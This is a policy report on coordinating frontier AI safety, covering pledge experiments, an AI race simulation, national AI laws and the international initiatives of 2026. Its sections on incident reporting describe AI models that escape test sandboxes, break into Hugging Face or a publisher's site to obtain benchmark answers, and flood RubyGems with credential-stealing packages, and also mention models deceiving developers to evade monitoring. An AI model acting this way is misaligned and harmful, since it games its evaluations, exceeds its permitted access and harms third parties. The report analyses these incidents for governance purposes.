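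Players mostly kept their word. In the unequal version, groups pledged an average of €71 for the last seven rounds and paid €72. Players whose payments differed more from their pledges were less likely to be in a successful group, although the cause could run the other way, since players who expect their group to miss the target have good reason to stop paying. Early payments also mattered. In round 4 of the two unequal versions, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed.

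### Pledge and review

The Paris climate agreement asks countries to set their own pledges and then reviews their progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested that idea in a game with 195 students in groups of five. Each player had 5 black poker chips worth €0.10 each, 15 red chips worth €1 each, and a separate fund of €19. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each player lost €20. Above 50, each further chip cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points.

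Once the group has passed 50, a red chip costs the giver €1 and brings the giver €0.05, plus €0.40 from a two-percentage-point cut in the chance of losing €20. The giver therefore loses €0.55, while the five players together gain €2.25. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each player ends with €24 if everyone gives everything and €14.50 if nobody gives anything.

Each player first proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. Each then pledged a number of chips and contributed in two stages, seeing the others' choices after each step. In three of the four treatments, players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Depending on the treatment, they did this after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

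Reviews mostly affected players' targets and pledges rather than their contributions. Players proposed an average target of 79 chips without a review and about 92 with one, whether it came straight after the pledges or at the end. Pledges also rose. Contributions rose by at most 19 per cent, in the groups reviewed at the end, and that increase was not statistically significant (P = 0.112). It lowered the average chance of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent. In all four treatments, the average pledge was lower than the target, and the average contribution was lower than the pledge.

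With one exception, players who pledged little gave little, but players who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes gave almost nothing. Only low pledges were therefore good evidence of what a player would do. If governments behave similarly, a refusal to sign a summit declaration gives other governments better evidence of what a country will do than a signature does.

A few players could also make a group fail. Barrett and Dannenberg defined a free rider as anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The 11 most successful groups had 0.09 free riders on average, and the 6 that made catastrophe certain had 1.66. Players who had been willing to give reduced their contributions once they saw others free riding. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar split in a related experiment, where communication did not change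 the behavior of genuine free riders but helped cooperative players keep contributing when the group fell behind.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Students kept their pledges in the first of these experiments and fell short of them in the second. One difference is that the students in Tavoni's experiment knew they needed exactly €120, while those in Barrett and Dannenberg's knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 50 and 100 chips. A computerised wheel picked the exact number after they had finished playing.

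Other experiments have varied this uncertainty on its own. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe one that Barrett and Dannenberg published in 2014, with groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips with €11 and stood to lose €15 if the group bought too few. Players made non-binding proposals and pledges. When they knew that the group needed 150 chips, 80 per cent of groups avoided the loss. When the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160 chips, or in any wider range tested, no group did. With a narrower range of 145 to 155, 40 per cent of groups avoided the loss.

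Hurlstone and colleagues then tried a repeated version with 240 people in Australia, in groups of six with $40 each, ten rounds and a 90 per cent loss for groups that fell short. The players made proposals and pledges in rounds 1 and 6. Ten groups played under each of four conditions:

| What players knew about the amount needed | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
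| Between $0 and $240 | 42% |
| Between $0 and $240, then from round 6 between $84 and $156 | 38% |
| Between $0 and $240, then from round 6 between $108 and $132 | 61% |

The gap between 42 and 61 per cent could be chance, as there were only ten groups in each condition. The pledges followed a clearer pattern. When the amount was known, proposals, pledges and payments were nearly the same. When the range was widest, people pledged less than they proposed and paid less than they pledged. Even the groups with the narrow range could have removed the risk cheaply by paying $132, or $22 a person, but only two of the ten did.

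Players in such games still cooperate when they are unsure how large the loss will be, but uncertainty about the threshold that triggers it turns a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Frontier AI looks closer to the second case, since nobody can say at what level of capability a model becomes catastrophic. Better testing might narrow the range of possible thresholds, but judging by these results, it would have to narrow it a lot before pledges became much more reliable.

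### Simulated AI races

A tabletop exercise called Intelligence Rising includes rivalry, secrecy and companies, which climate games leave out. Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams commit without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens. Late in the game, the teams can build radically transformative AI, AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a dice roll partly determines whether it is safe.

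*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The groups included university courses, think tanks, student groups, AI companies and conference-goers, but few were made up of government officials. At least 39 games had some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. In most games companies raced, governments reacted late, and teams behaved well in public while cheating in private. In one example of play, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance the frontier until all the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret. Races often ended in hurried negotiations between the two states, and teams often broke any resulting agreement in the closing minutes.

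The theory of repeated games predicts that last pattern for a final round, but the format may also contribute to it, because players who know that a session is about to end can tell which round is their last, and governments usually can't. The best results came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over simulated years and then agreed on rigorous verification.

This exercise is much weaker evidence than the laboratory work. It had no comparison group that played without agreements. The three facilitators helped to design the game, ruled on the players' moves and wrote up the lessons, and they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. By design, companies in the game race ahead unless governments act first, so the frequency of races partly reflects the rules. The exercise does show some ways informed people tried to get round an agreement, including secret research,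 theft of model weights and bribing a rival's staff.

### From volunteers to governments

The students in Magdeburg earned €17.23 on average for about an hour. A government deciding whether to slow its own AI industry has far more at stake, and Sally's finding about money suggests that the results can't simply be scaled up. The comparisons between experimental conditions are safer to apply to governments than the percentages. There is no strong reason to think that knowing where the danger lies would help students keep their pledges but not ministers, though the size of the benefit could be very different.

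Promises are also easier to keep in the laboratory than in practice. A computer immediately and accurately showed every player what the others had paid, whereas a government may need months to learn that a rival has skipped a test, if it learns at all. Players had to answer questions correctly to show that they understood the payoffs, but governments disagree about how much an AI race would harm them.

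The students were anonymous, however, so nobody could find out afterwards who had broken a pledge. A government signs in its own name and will need its partners again on trade or defence. Governments could therefore be more likely than strangers to keep their pledges to each other.

Unlike student participants, ministers answer to voters. In the experiment behind *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, groups of 18 split into six "countries" that elected representatives to pay into the common account. Voters often voted out representatives who had paid a fair share, and they significantly preferred candidates who pledged to be selfish. Those candidates kept their pledges once elected. Most groups still reached the target by the third game, but only because the remaining fair representatives paid more to make up for the selfish ones.

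In all the laboratory games, players carry out their own pledges, so a student who pledged €14 could pay it. Governments, by contrast, make pledges that AI companies must carry out.

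## National AI safety policies compared

A government's domestic rules largely determine whether AI companies carry out its pledges. The EU, China, South Korea and several US states have adopted binding rules that cover advanced models. The US federal government, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada rely mainly on companies' cooperation.

The table compares the main rules adopted by December 2026. Several depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

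| Jurisdiction and main rule | Which models | Who tests before release | Incidents to report | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal: Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Those the National Security Agency designates for their hacking ability | The company; officials get up to 30 days' access if it volunteers | None | No penalty |
| California: SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | The company | "Critical safety incidents", to the Office of Emergency Services in 15 days; to a suitable authority in 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
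| New York: RAISE Act (in force 1 January 2027) | As in California | The company | The same incidents, to the Department of Financial Services in 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| EU: AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The company, including by simulated attacks | "Serious incidents", to the AI Office without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
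| United Kingdom: no statute on frontier models | – | The company; the AI Security Institute by agreement | None specific to AI | None specific to AI |
| China: Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) and cybersecurity rules | Services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever their compute | The company, then regulators, before launch | Illegal content; serious cybersecurity incidents, within 4 hours for most network operators | Suspension of the service, fines |
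| Japan: AI Promotion Act (2025) | AI in general | The company, under voluntary guidelines | None by a deadline; companies must cooperate with the government | Guidance and advice, no fines |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | Safety duties from 10²⁶ operations | The company, which sends its results to the science ministry | No deadline for single incidents; the company must have a system for handling them | An order to correct, then up to 30 million won |
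| Canada: voluntary code (2023); a proposed AI act lapsed in January 2025 | Advanced generative systems | The company | None by law; signatories promise to keep a database of incidents | None |

### Which models count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, so the developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations has safety duties in the EU but none under SB 53.

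Compute is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the legal research group LawAI expects more efficient training to produce models that outperform today's frontier models despite being trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. LawAI therefore wants California to attach the reporting duty to the developer, whichever of its models is involved.

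The American federal government instead judges models by their abilities. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". The agency, which handles electronic intelligence, bases the decision on classified tests of hacking ability. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of these tests and may never learn the results. Tests of ability do not go out of date when training becomes cheaper, but these could miss a model that is poor at hacking and good at helping someone make a pathogen.

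Rules that begin at release also miss the models that companies use only internally, which may be their most capable. China's Interim Measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. The EU's AI Act clearly applies once a model is on the European market, but lawyers disagree about what it requires before then. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. LawAI points out that developers decide which assessments to carry out, so they can limit what the state learns by assessing less.

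### Who tests, and what a breach costs

China is the only jurisdiction in the table that requires some developers to undergo a government review before launch. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the cyberspace regulator. The tests focus on forbidden content, such as material the state considers subversive, and much less on weapons or loss of control.

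The American order lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whereas elsewhere companies test their own models. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, found no stated purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding whether a model is covered. The order also gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's AI testing centre, only a consultative role. It is unclear whether the new access will feed into the centre's existing agreements with companies.

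SB 53 doesn't require outside testing either. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess its models and, with each model release, report how far they were involved. In 2026 California passed two further laws, which set up a framework for independent verification bodies and a register of AI auditors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) then proposed compulsory independent testing, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. The legislature has not enacted these November recommendations.

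The penalties differ by several orders of magnitude. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could face an EU fine of up to $600 million. California could fine it $1 million per violation. South Korea could fine it 30 million won, about $20,000, and only after it ignored an order to correct the problem. The South Korean government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

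Suppose again that skipping tests saves a company $300 million. Only the EU's maximum fine is larger, and it deters the company only if the company expects at least a 50% chance of paying it in full. The Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August 2026, so companies have little experience for estimating that chance. A suspended service in China or a scandal among business customers could also cost a company far more than $1 million.

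SB 53 also makes a company's own promise legally binding. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and must not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. The California Legislature found that major developers had already made such frameworks standard practice, but that not all developers report consistently enough. The law does not appear to be a delayed result of the 2024 Seoul summit, where several companies promised frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and the Legislature mentions no summit in its findings.

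### A model breaks out of a test

Suppose a company in San Francisco is testing the hacking skills of a model that it already sells in Europe and Asia, though not in China. The model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On 10 December 2026, staff discover that the model escaped its sandbox, the sealed computing environment used for the test, then entered a German publisher's website and copied an unpublished answer key. Nobody is hurt and no personal data leaks.

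| Jurisdiction | Whom the AI rules require the company to tell | By when |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Office, on the Commission's reading of the law | Without undue delay; 15 December if the company has signed the code |
| California | Probably nobody | 25 December if the incident did qualify |
| New York | Nobody yet | From January 2027, 72 hours for incidents that qualify |
| United States, federal | Nobody | – |
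| United Kingdom | Nobody | – |
| China | Nobody, as the company does not operate there | – |
| Japan | Nobody, though it must cooperate if the government investigates | No deadline |
| South Korea | Nobody about this incident alone | No deadline |
| Canada | Nobody | – |

California's answer is surprising because SB 53 is partly meant to make developers report incidents. The law has four categories of critical safety incident, and three require that someone has already been harmed. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that this category applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The San Francisco company could reasonably argue that a stolen answer key does not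 show such a risk.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a benchmark. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to LawAI. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state's AI law. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, which did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

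OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but even in the EU the duty to report such an attack is not entirely clear. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI notes that "property" seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude a stolen file. The Commission's guidelines also include serious cybersecurity breaches, and the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. Neither the guidelines nor the code binds companies or courts, though the Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines.

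One report is also weak evidence that the European rules work, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public on 16 July and OpenAI had little left to hide. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded the public software repository RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

If the model had instead disabled a hospital's systems and a patient had been injured, the company would have had to tell California by 25 December, because this would be a loss of control causing bodily injury. New York's law would have allowed 72 hours, and the EU's code between two and fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm. For most breakouts so far, the definition of a reportable incident has mattered more than New York's much-discussed shorter deadline, because the breakouts did not trigger any deadline.

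Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's reporting rule requires the company to warn the German publisher, and a report to one government might not reach another. The Californian authorities may pass reports to the federal government, but it is unclear whether the law lets them share reports with other states. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements. Unenforced promises depend on quick detection, and reports that stay in Sacramento or Brussels do little to provide it.

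### Coordination, convergence and divergence

New York's law is the clearest case of one government adjusting its rules to another's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version in March 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, shows how much the text changed.

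| | New York, December 2025 | New York, March 2026 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm that counts as catastrophic | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | As New York, March 2026 |
| Developers with the full duties | Those spending over $5 million on one model and $100 million in total on compute | Those with revenue over $500 million | As New York, March 2026 |
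| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

Cooley found that New York copied California's definition of catastrophic risk and took its definition of a frontier model almost word for word. This was one-way coordination, since California changed nothing, and it weakened New York's law in most respects. It is unclear from the text alone whether Governor Hochul wanted uniform rules or simply a lighter law. She also proposed California's 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents, but legislators held out for 72 hours, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

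Illinois later adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident. All three states have also prepared for a possible federal law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes clauses that let developers meet some state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards.

The evidence points more to convergence than divergence between countries. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without supervision, or evade control. The EU's code lists almost the same dangers and adds harmful manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report* also discusses these dangers, as does version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025.

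China nominated an expert to the panel that advised on the international report, so contact may explain some of the resemblance. But the framework's first version warned about weapons and loss of control in September 2024, four months after the interim international report and four months before the first full one. Governments that read the same research could well arrive at the same list without coordinating. Participants in a dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised also saw views of AI risk converging, and partly credited scientific reports.

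Governments that list the same dangers impose different duties. China's framework is guidance, and its compulsory tests focus on content. South Korea and California use the same compute threshold, but their fines differ by a factor of fifty. Policies have also moved in opposite directions during 2026. California is considering compulsory outside testing, while the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has delayed the AI Act's "high-risk" duties by 16 months. Those duties cover uses such as screening job applicants, so the delay doesn't affect the rules for frontier models.

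### Why governments chose differently

Industrial strategy explains much of the lighter regulation. President Trump declared in his order that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Japan's law is mainly about promoting AI, and the Japanese government has said it wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world to develop and use the technology. The European Commission presented the Digital Omnibus as a way to cut costs for European businesses. A country with few frontier developers also gains little from strict rules on them, and may hope light rules will attract investment.

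Washington regulates AI's hacking ability before anything else because of security concerns. The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. Britain also shifted toward security in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In China, security includes political stability, so regulators check a chatbot's answers before the public can use the chatbot.

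Domestic politics has more influence on American state laws. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. SB 53 was a weaker compromise. In September 2026, after the breakouts, he ordered officials to draft rules that included some of the vetoed requirements. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the change to growing public alarm and describes him as a likely presidential candidate in 2028. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed the vetoed bill, now wants SB 53 strengthened. The breakouts appear to have influenced California's policy in 2026 more than the New Delhi summit in February did.

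Governments within one country can also disagree over AI safety policy. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican legislator's bill on frontier AI. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 had already set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An American delegation that signs a summit text therefore represents a federal government that is trying to limit some of the country's strictest AI rules.

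### One rulebook or many

Companies complain most about the cost of differing rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, warned in December 2026 that states could define AI products differently and leave businesses unsure which rules apply. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that small firms would suffer most and that some might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. Schruers's association estimates that replacing state AI laws with a single federal rule would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

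That figure, in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), is weak evidence about frontier safety. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster adoption of AI, on its own assumptions. It also reflects state AI laws of every kind, and legislatures passed 131 of those in 2025. Very few concern frontier models, and those that do affect only a handful of large companies. These companies can pay for 10²⁶ operations of computing, so filling in two incident forms would probably be a small expense for them.

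Duplicate reporting requirements may still reduce safety as well as raise costs. In the first days after a breakout, the staff who understand what happened are also the ones who must contain it. If each regulator wants a different report by a different deadline, those staff have less time for containment.

The case for varied AI policies is that little is known about which approaches work. Doug Fiefia, the legislator behind the Utah bill, calls states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He opposes a proposal to block state rules for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly supports disclosure rules because detailed requirements cannot keep up with the technology.

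Governments that adopt the same rules can also repeat the same mistake. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of an incident, and it doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack. The EU, which had different wording and a regulator willing to read it broadly, received a report from OpenAI. One case can't settle the matter, particularly as OpenAI may have reported out of goodwill. But if every government had copied California's definition, no regulator would have had even a plausible claim to a report.

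The two sides disagree less than it seems because they are often talking about different parts of a law. Agreeing on a common form, or on what "frontier model" means, is a coordination problem. Agreeing on how strict to be is closer to a cooperation problem, and requiring everyone to match may weaken the stricter laws, as it did with New York's audits.

Congress is debating how far federal AI safety law should override state law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also widen incident reporting, but that her Republican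 co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes.

No government can set such a floor for other countries, so any international version would depend on persuasion or example. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the way California applies SB 53 to influence AI governance abroad as well as in the United States. OpenAI has called for common global standards for incident reporting, and LawAI suggests that the EU's regime could be the starting point once the Commission clarifies what counts as a serious incident. A common standard would need to include escapes in which nobody is hurt, because otherwise it would only set deadlines for reporting disasters that governments already know about.

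## Whether the initiatives of 2026 refer to one another

Governments and companies launched at least half a dozen international or joint initiatives on AI between June and November 2026. If they were coordinating, the later texts should show it, for instance by borrowing an earlier definition of a serious incident or giving work to an existing body. Few did so openly, although many governments and companies signed more than one text.

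### Six months of initiatives

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, on 15–17 June. The heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined them for a working session, which the G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto describes as a first. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders responded to the rapid progress of frontier models by giving their finance ministers and central bank governors a task. The ministers and governors were to assess how these models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

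The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. The scheme could matter more than the statement, because Washington could withdraw access from a government that broke its promises. It was still only under discussion at Évian.

The United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July. The General Assembly had created the dialogue in August 2025, along with a scientific panel of 40 experts whose assessments inform it. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of governance. Tanner and colleagues record that he also warned against letting AI "vibe-code" (write software that nobody checks closely) the future.

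The G20, which includes both the United States and China, put more weight on growth. Its *AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated 2 September, opens with AI's promise for productivity, competitiveness and science. All 20 members also endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding text backed by the United States. The principles favour light, sector-by-sector regulation and discourage governments from setting up new regulatory agencies.

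Later that month, by contrast, 20 countries issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly, which appears to be the Finnish-Norwegian "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the signatories cited AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They wanted UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. On the same day, President Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

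A week later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Each company promised four layers of control over its frontier models, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
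2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

On 9 November, President Macron met with about 50 participants, mostly by video, and the meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, shared warnings about serious incidents, and clearer responsibilities for developers and governments. Two weeks later, Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

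The United States and China also lead their own groupings. Pax Silica, which Washington launched in December 2025, covers chip and mineral supply chains. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and now has a founding agreement for it. The two governments also have a direct channel for AI incidents, which dates from 26 September, and "minimum guardrails" followed in Shenzhen on 19 November. The channel could help with slow detection, but only if each side reports incidents that the other would not have discovered anyway.

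### The links between the texts

| Initiative | Who signed or took part | Existing bodies it relies on | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 leaders' statement, 17 June | G7, with support from Egypt, Kenya and South Korea | National finance ministries, central banks and regulators | Whether officials deliver the assessment |
| UN Global Dialogue, 6 July | Open to all UN members | The UN's own scientific panel | Whether the panel reports each year |
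| Statement by 20 countries, 22 September | Canada, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Norway, South Africa, Turkey and 13 others | None; it proposes a new one | Whether UN members start talks on an institution |
| White House Accord, 29 September | President Trump and six companies | None outside the companies | Internal teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
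| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries, ten companies, four civil-society groups | The International Network of AI safety institutes | Whether a public repository of test results appears |
| Guterres's call, 23 November | The Secretary-General alone | None; it calls for independent oversight | A global framework by November 2027 |

Two of the six initiatives rely on an existing international body. One is the UN dialogue, but the UN created the panel it relies on at the same time as the dialogue, so the Paris Call is the only clear case of one forum using another's work. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the Paris Call's signatories would draw on existing mechanisms and on the International Network of AI safety institutes. It also describes the Paris meeting as a continuation of the contacts between political leaders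 and AI executives at Évian.

No initiative in the table is known to have adopted another's definition of frontier AI or of a serious incident. The Paris participants listed common standards for judging and reporting serious incidents among their priorities, which suggests they had none yet.

The link to the International Network is also weaker than it appears. Of the network's ten founding members, only Canada and France signed the Paris Call. The United Kingdom, Japan and the United States, which have their own testing institutes, did not sign. The signatories therefore plan to rely on work that other governments largely fund and control.

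By contrast, the G7 leaders' texts from Évian don't mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's own 2023 initiative, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers. The G7 governments can't have been unaware of it, because they wrote the code.

### Who signed what

Reports differ on whether Japan signed the Paris Call. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan among the governments that endorsed it at the start. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces a list from the Canadian prime minister's office that omits Japan and has six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* gives the same six, citing the French presidency.

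Japan did take part in the meeting, which probably explains the confusion. The leaders of eight countries joined Macron, but those of Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone did not sign. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part without signing. Japan could still sign, since the Call remains open. But according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. That is a reason to cooperate on technical methods without signing a common text.

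The overlap among companies is small:

| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both the White House Accord and the Paris Call | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Only the Accord | Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI |
| Only the Paris Call | Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |

Two of the 14 companies signed both texts, and neither text has a Chinese signatory. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House event without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and Microsoft then signed the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed the White House accord but not the Paris Call, which therefore lacks two of the largest developers. Its longer list of signatories does little to make up for their absence. Synthesia makes video avatars and Black Forest Labs makes image generators, so promises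 about models that could help build weapons or escape control require little of either company.

Sakana AI and Synthesia signed in Paris, although their home governments, Japan and the United Kingdom, did not. The Canadian company Cohere also signed. Global News reported that Ottawa had just announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, so the Canadian government now has a financial interest in a company whose promises it might want to check.

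Hugging Face was the victim when OpenAI's models escaped a test in July, and the two companies have now signed the same promise to share warnings.

Canada links more of the initiatives than any other government. It belongs to the G7 and the G20, and Prime Minister Mark Carney had spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. Canada also signed both the September statement and the Paris Call, as did Finland and Norway. Officials who work on several texts can carry ideas from one to the next even if the texts don't cite each other, so the September statement most likely influenced the Call through these three countries.

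Countries that sign several texts can also end up supporting positions that are hard to reconcile. Canada, Germany and Turkey belong to the G20, whose members endorsed principles that discourage new regulatory agencies. All three then signed a statement in favour of exploring an international institution for AI. A country could consistently support an international regulator while opposing a new domestic one. But an international institution that verifies promises would need people in each country with the expertise and authority to help it, and governments that avoid creating new agencies may lack such people.

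The United States and China appear together only in the G20 texts and their bilateral dealings. As Downs and colleagues would expect, a text acceptable to both countries and 18 others is unlikely to require much of any of them, and the Carolina Principles mainly call for light regulation.

### "Believe", "should" and "committed"

The verbs in these texts show how much the signatories promised. To check a promise, an outsider needs to know who must act, what they must do, by when, and to what standard. Most of the 2026 texts leave out at least one of these details.

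The main sentences of the White House Accord express opinions, which a company cannot violate. For example, the signatories wrote, "We believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". On legislation, they wrote only that "it may make sense to codify these steps". They made their promise at the end, writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which means it is not legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

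In September, the 20 countries wrote that UN members "should" explore an institution. Most of the 193 members had not signed, and a government could follow the advice by producing a single working paper. The G7 leaders' request is more modest, but they addressed it to their own ministers, who are expected to carry it out.

The Paris signatories used stronger language, committing to a common evaluation framework and better early warning, but qualifications weaken some of these commitments. The Next Web reported that the Call promises outside testing "where appropriate", and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes the companies as permitting "some" independent testing. According to Global News, signatories would "work to" develop the public repository, which does not commit them to finishing it. Libnanews reported that the French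 presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

The text with the weaker verbs therefore has the firmer dates, although they were added later. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. On 1 January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor and compare the answers. But the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor who starts in December will have to begin with the company's own rules.

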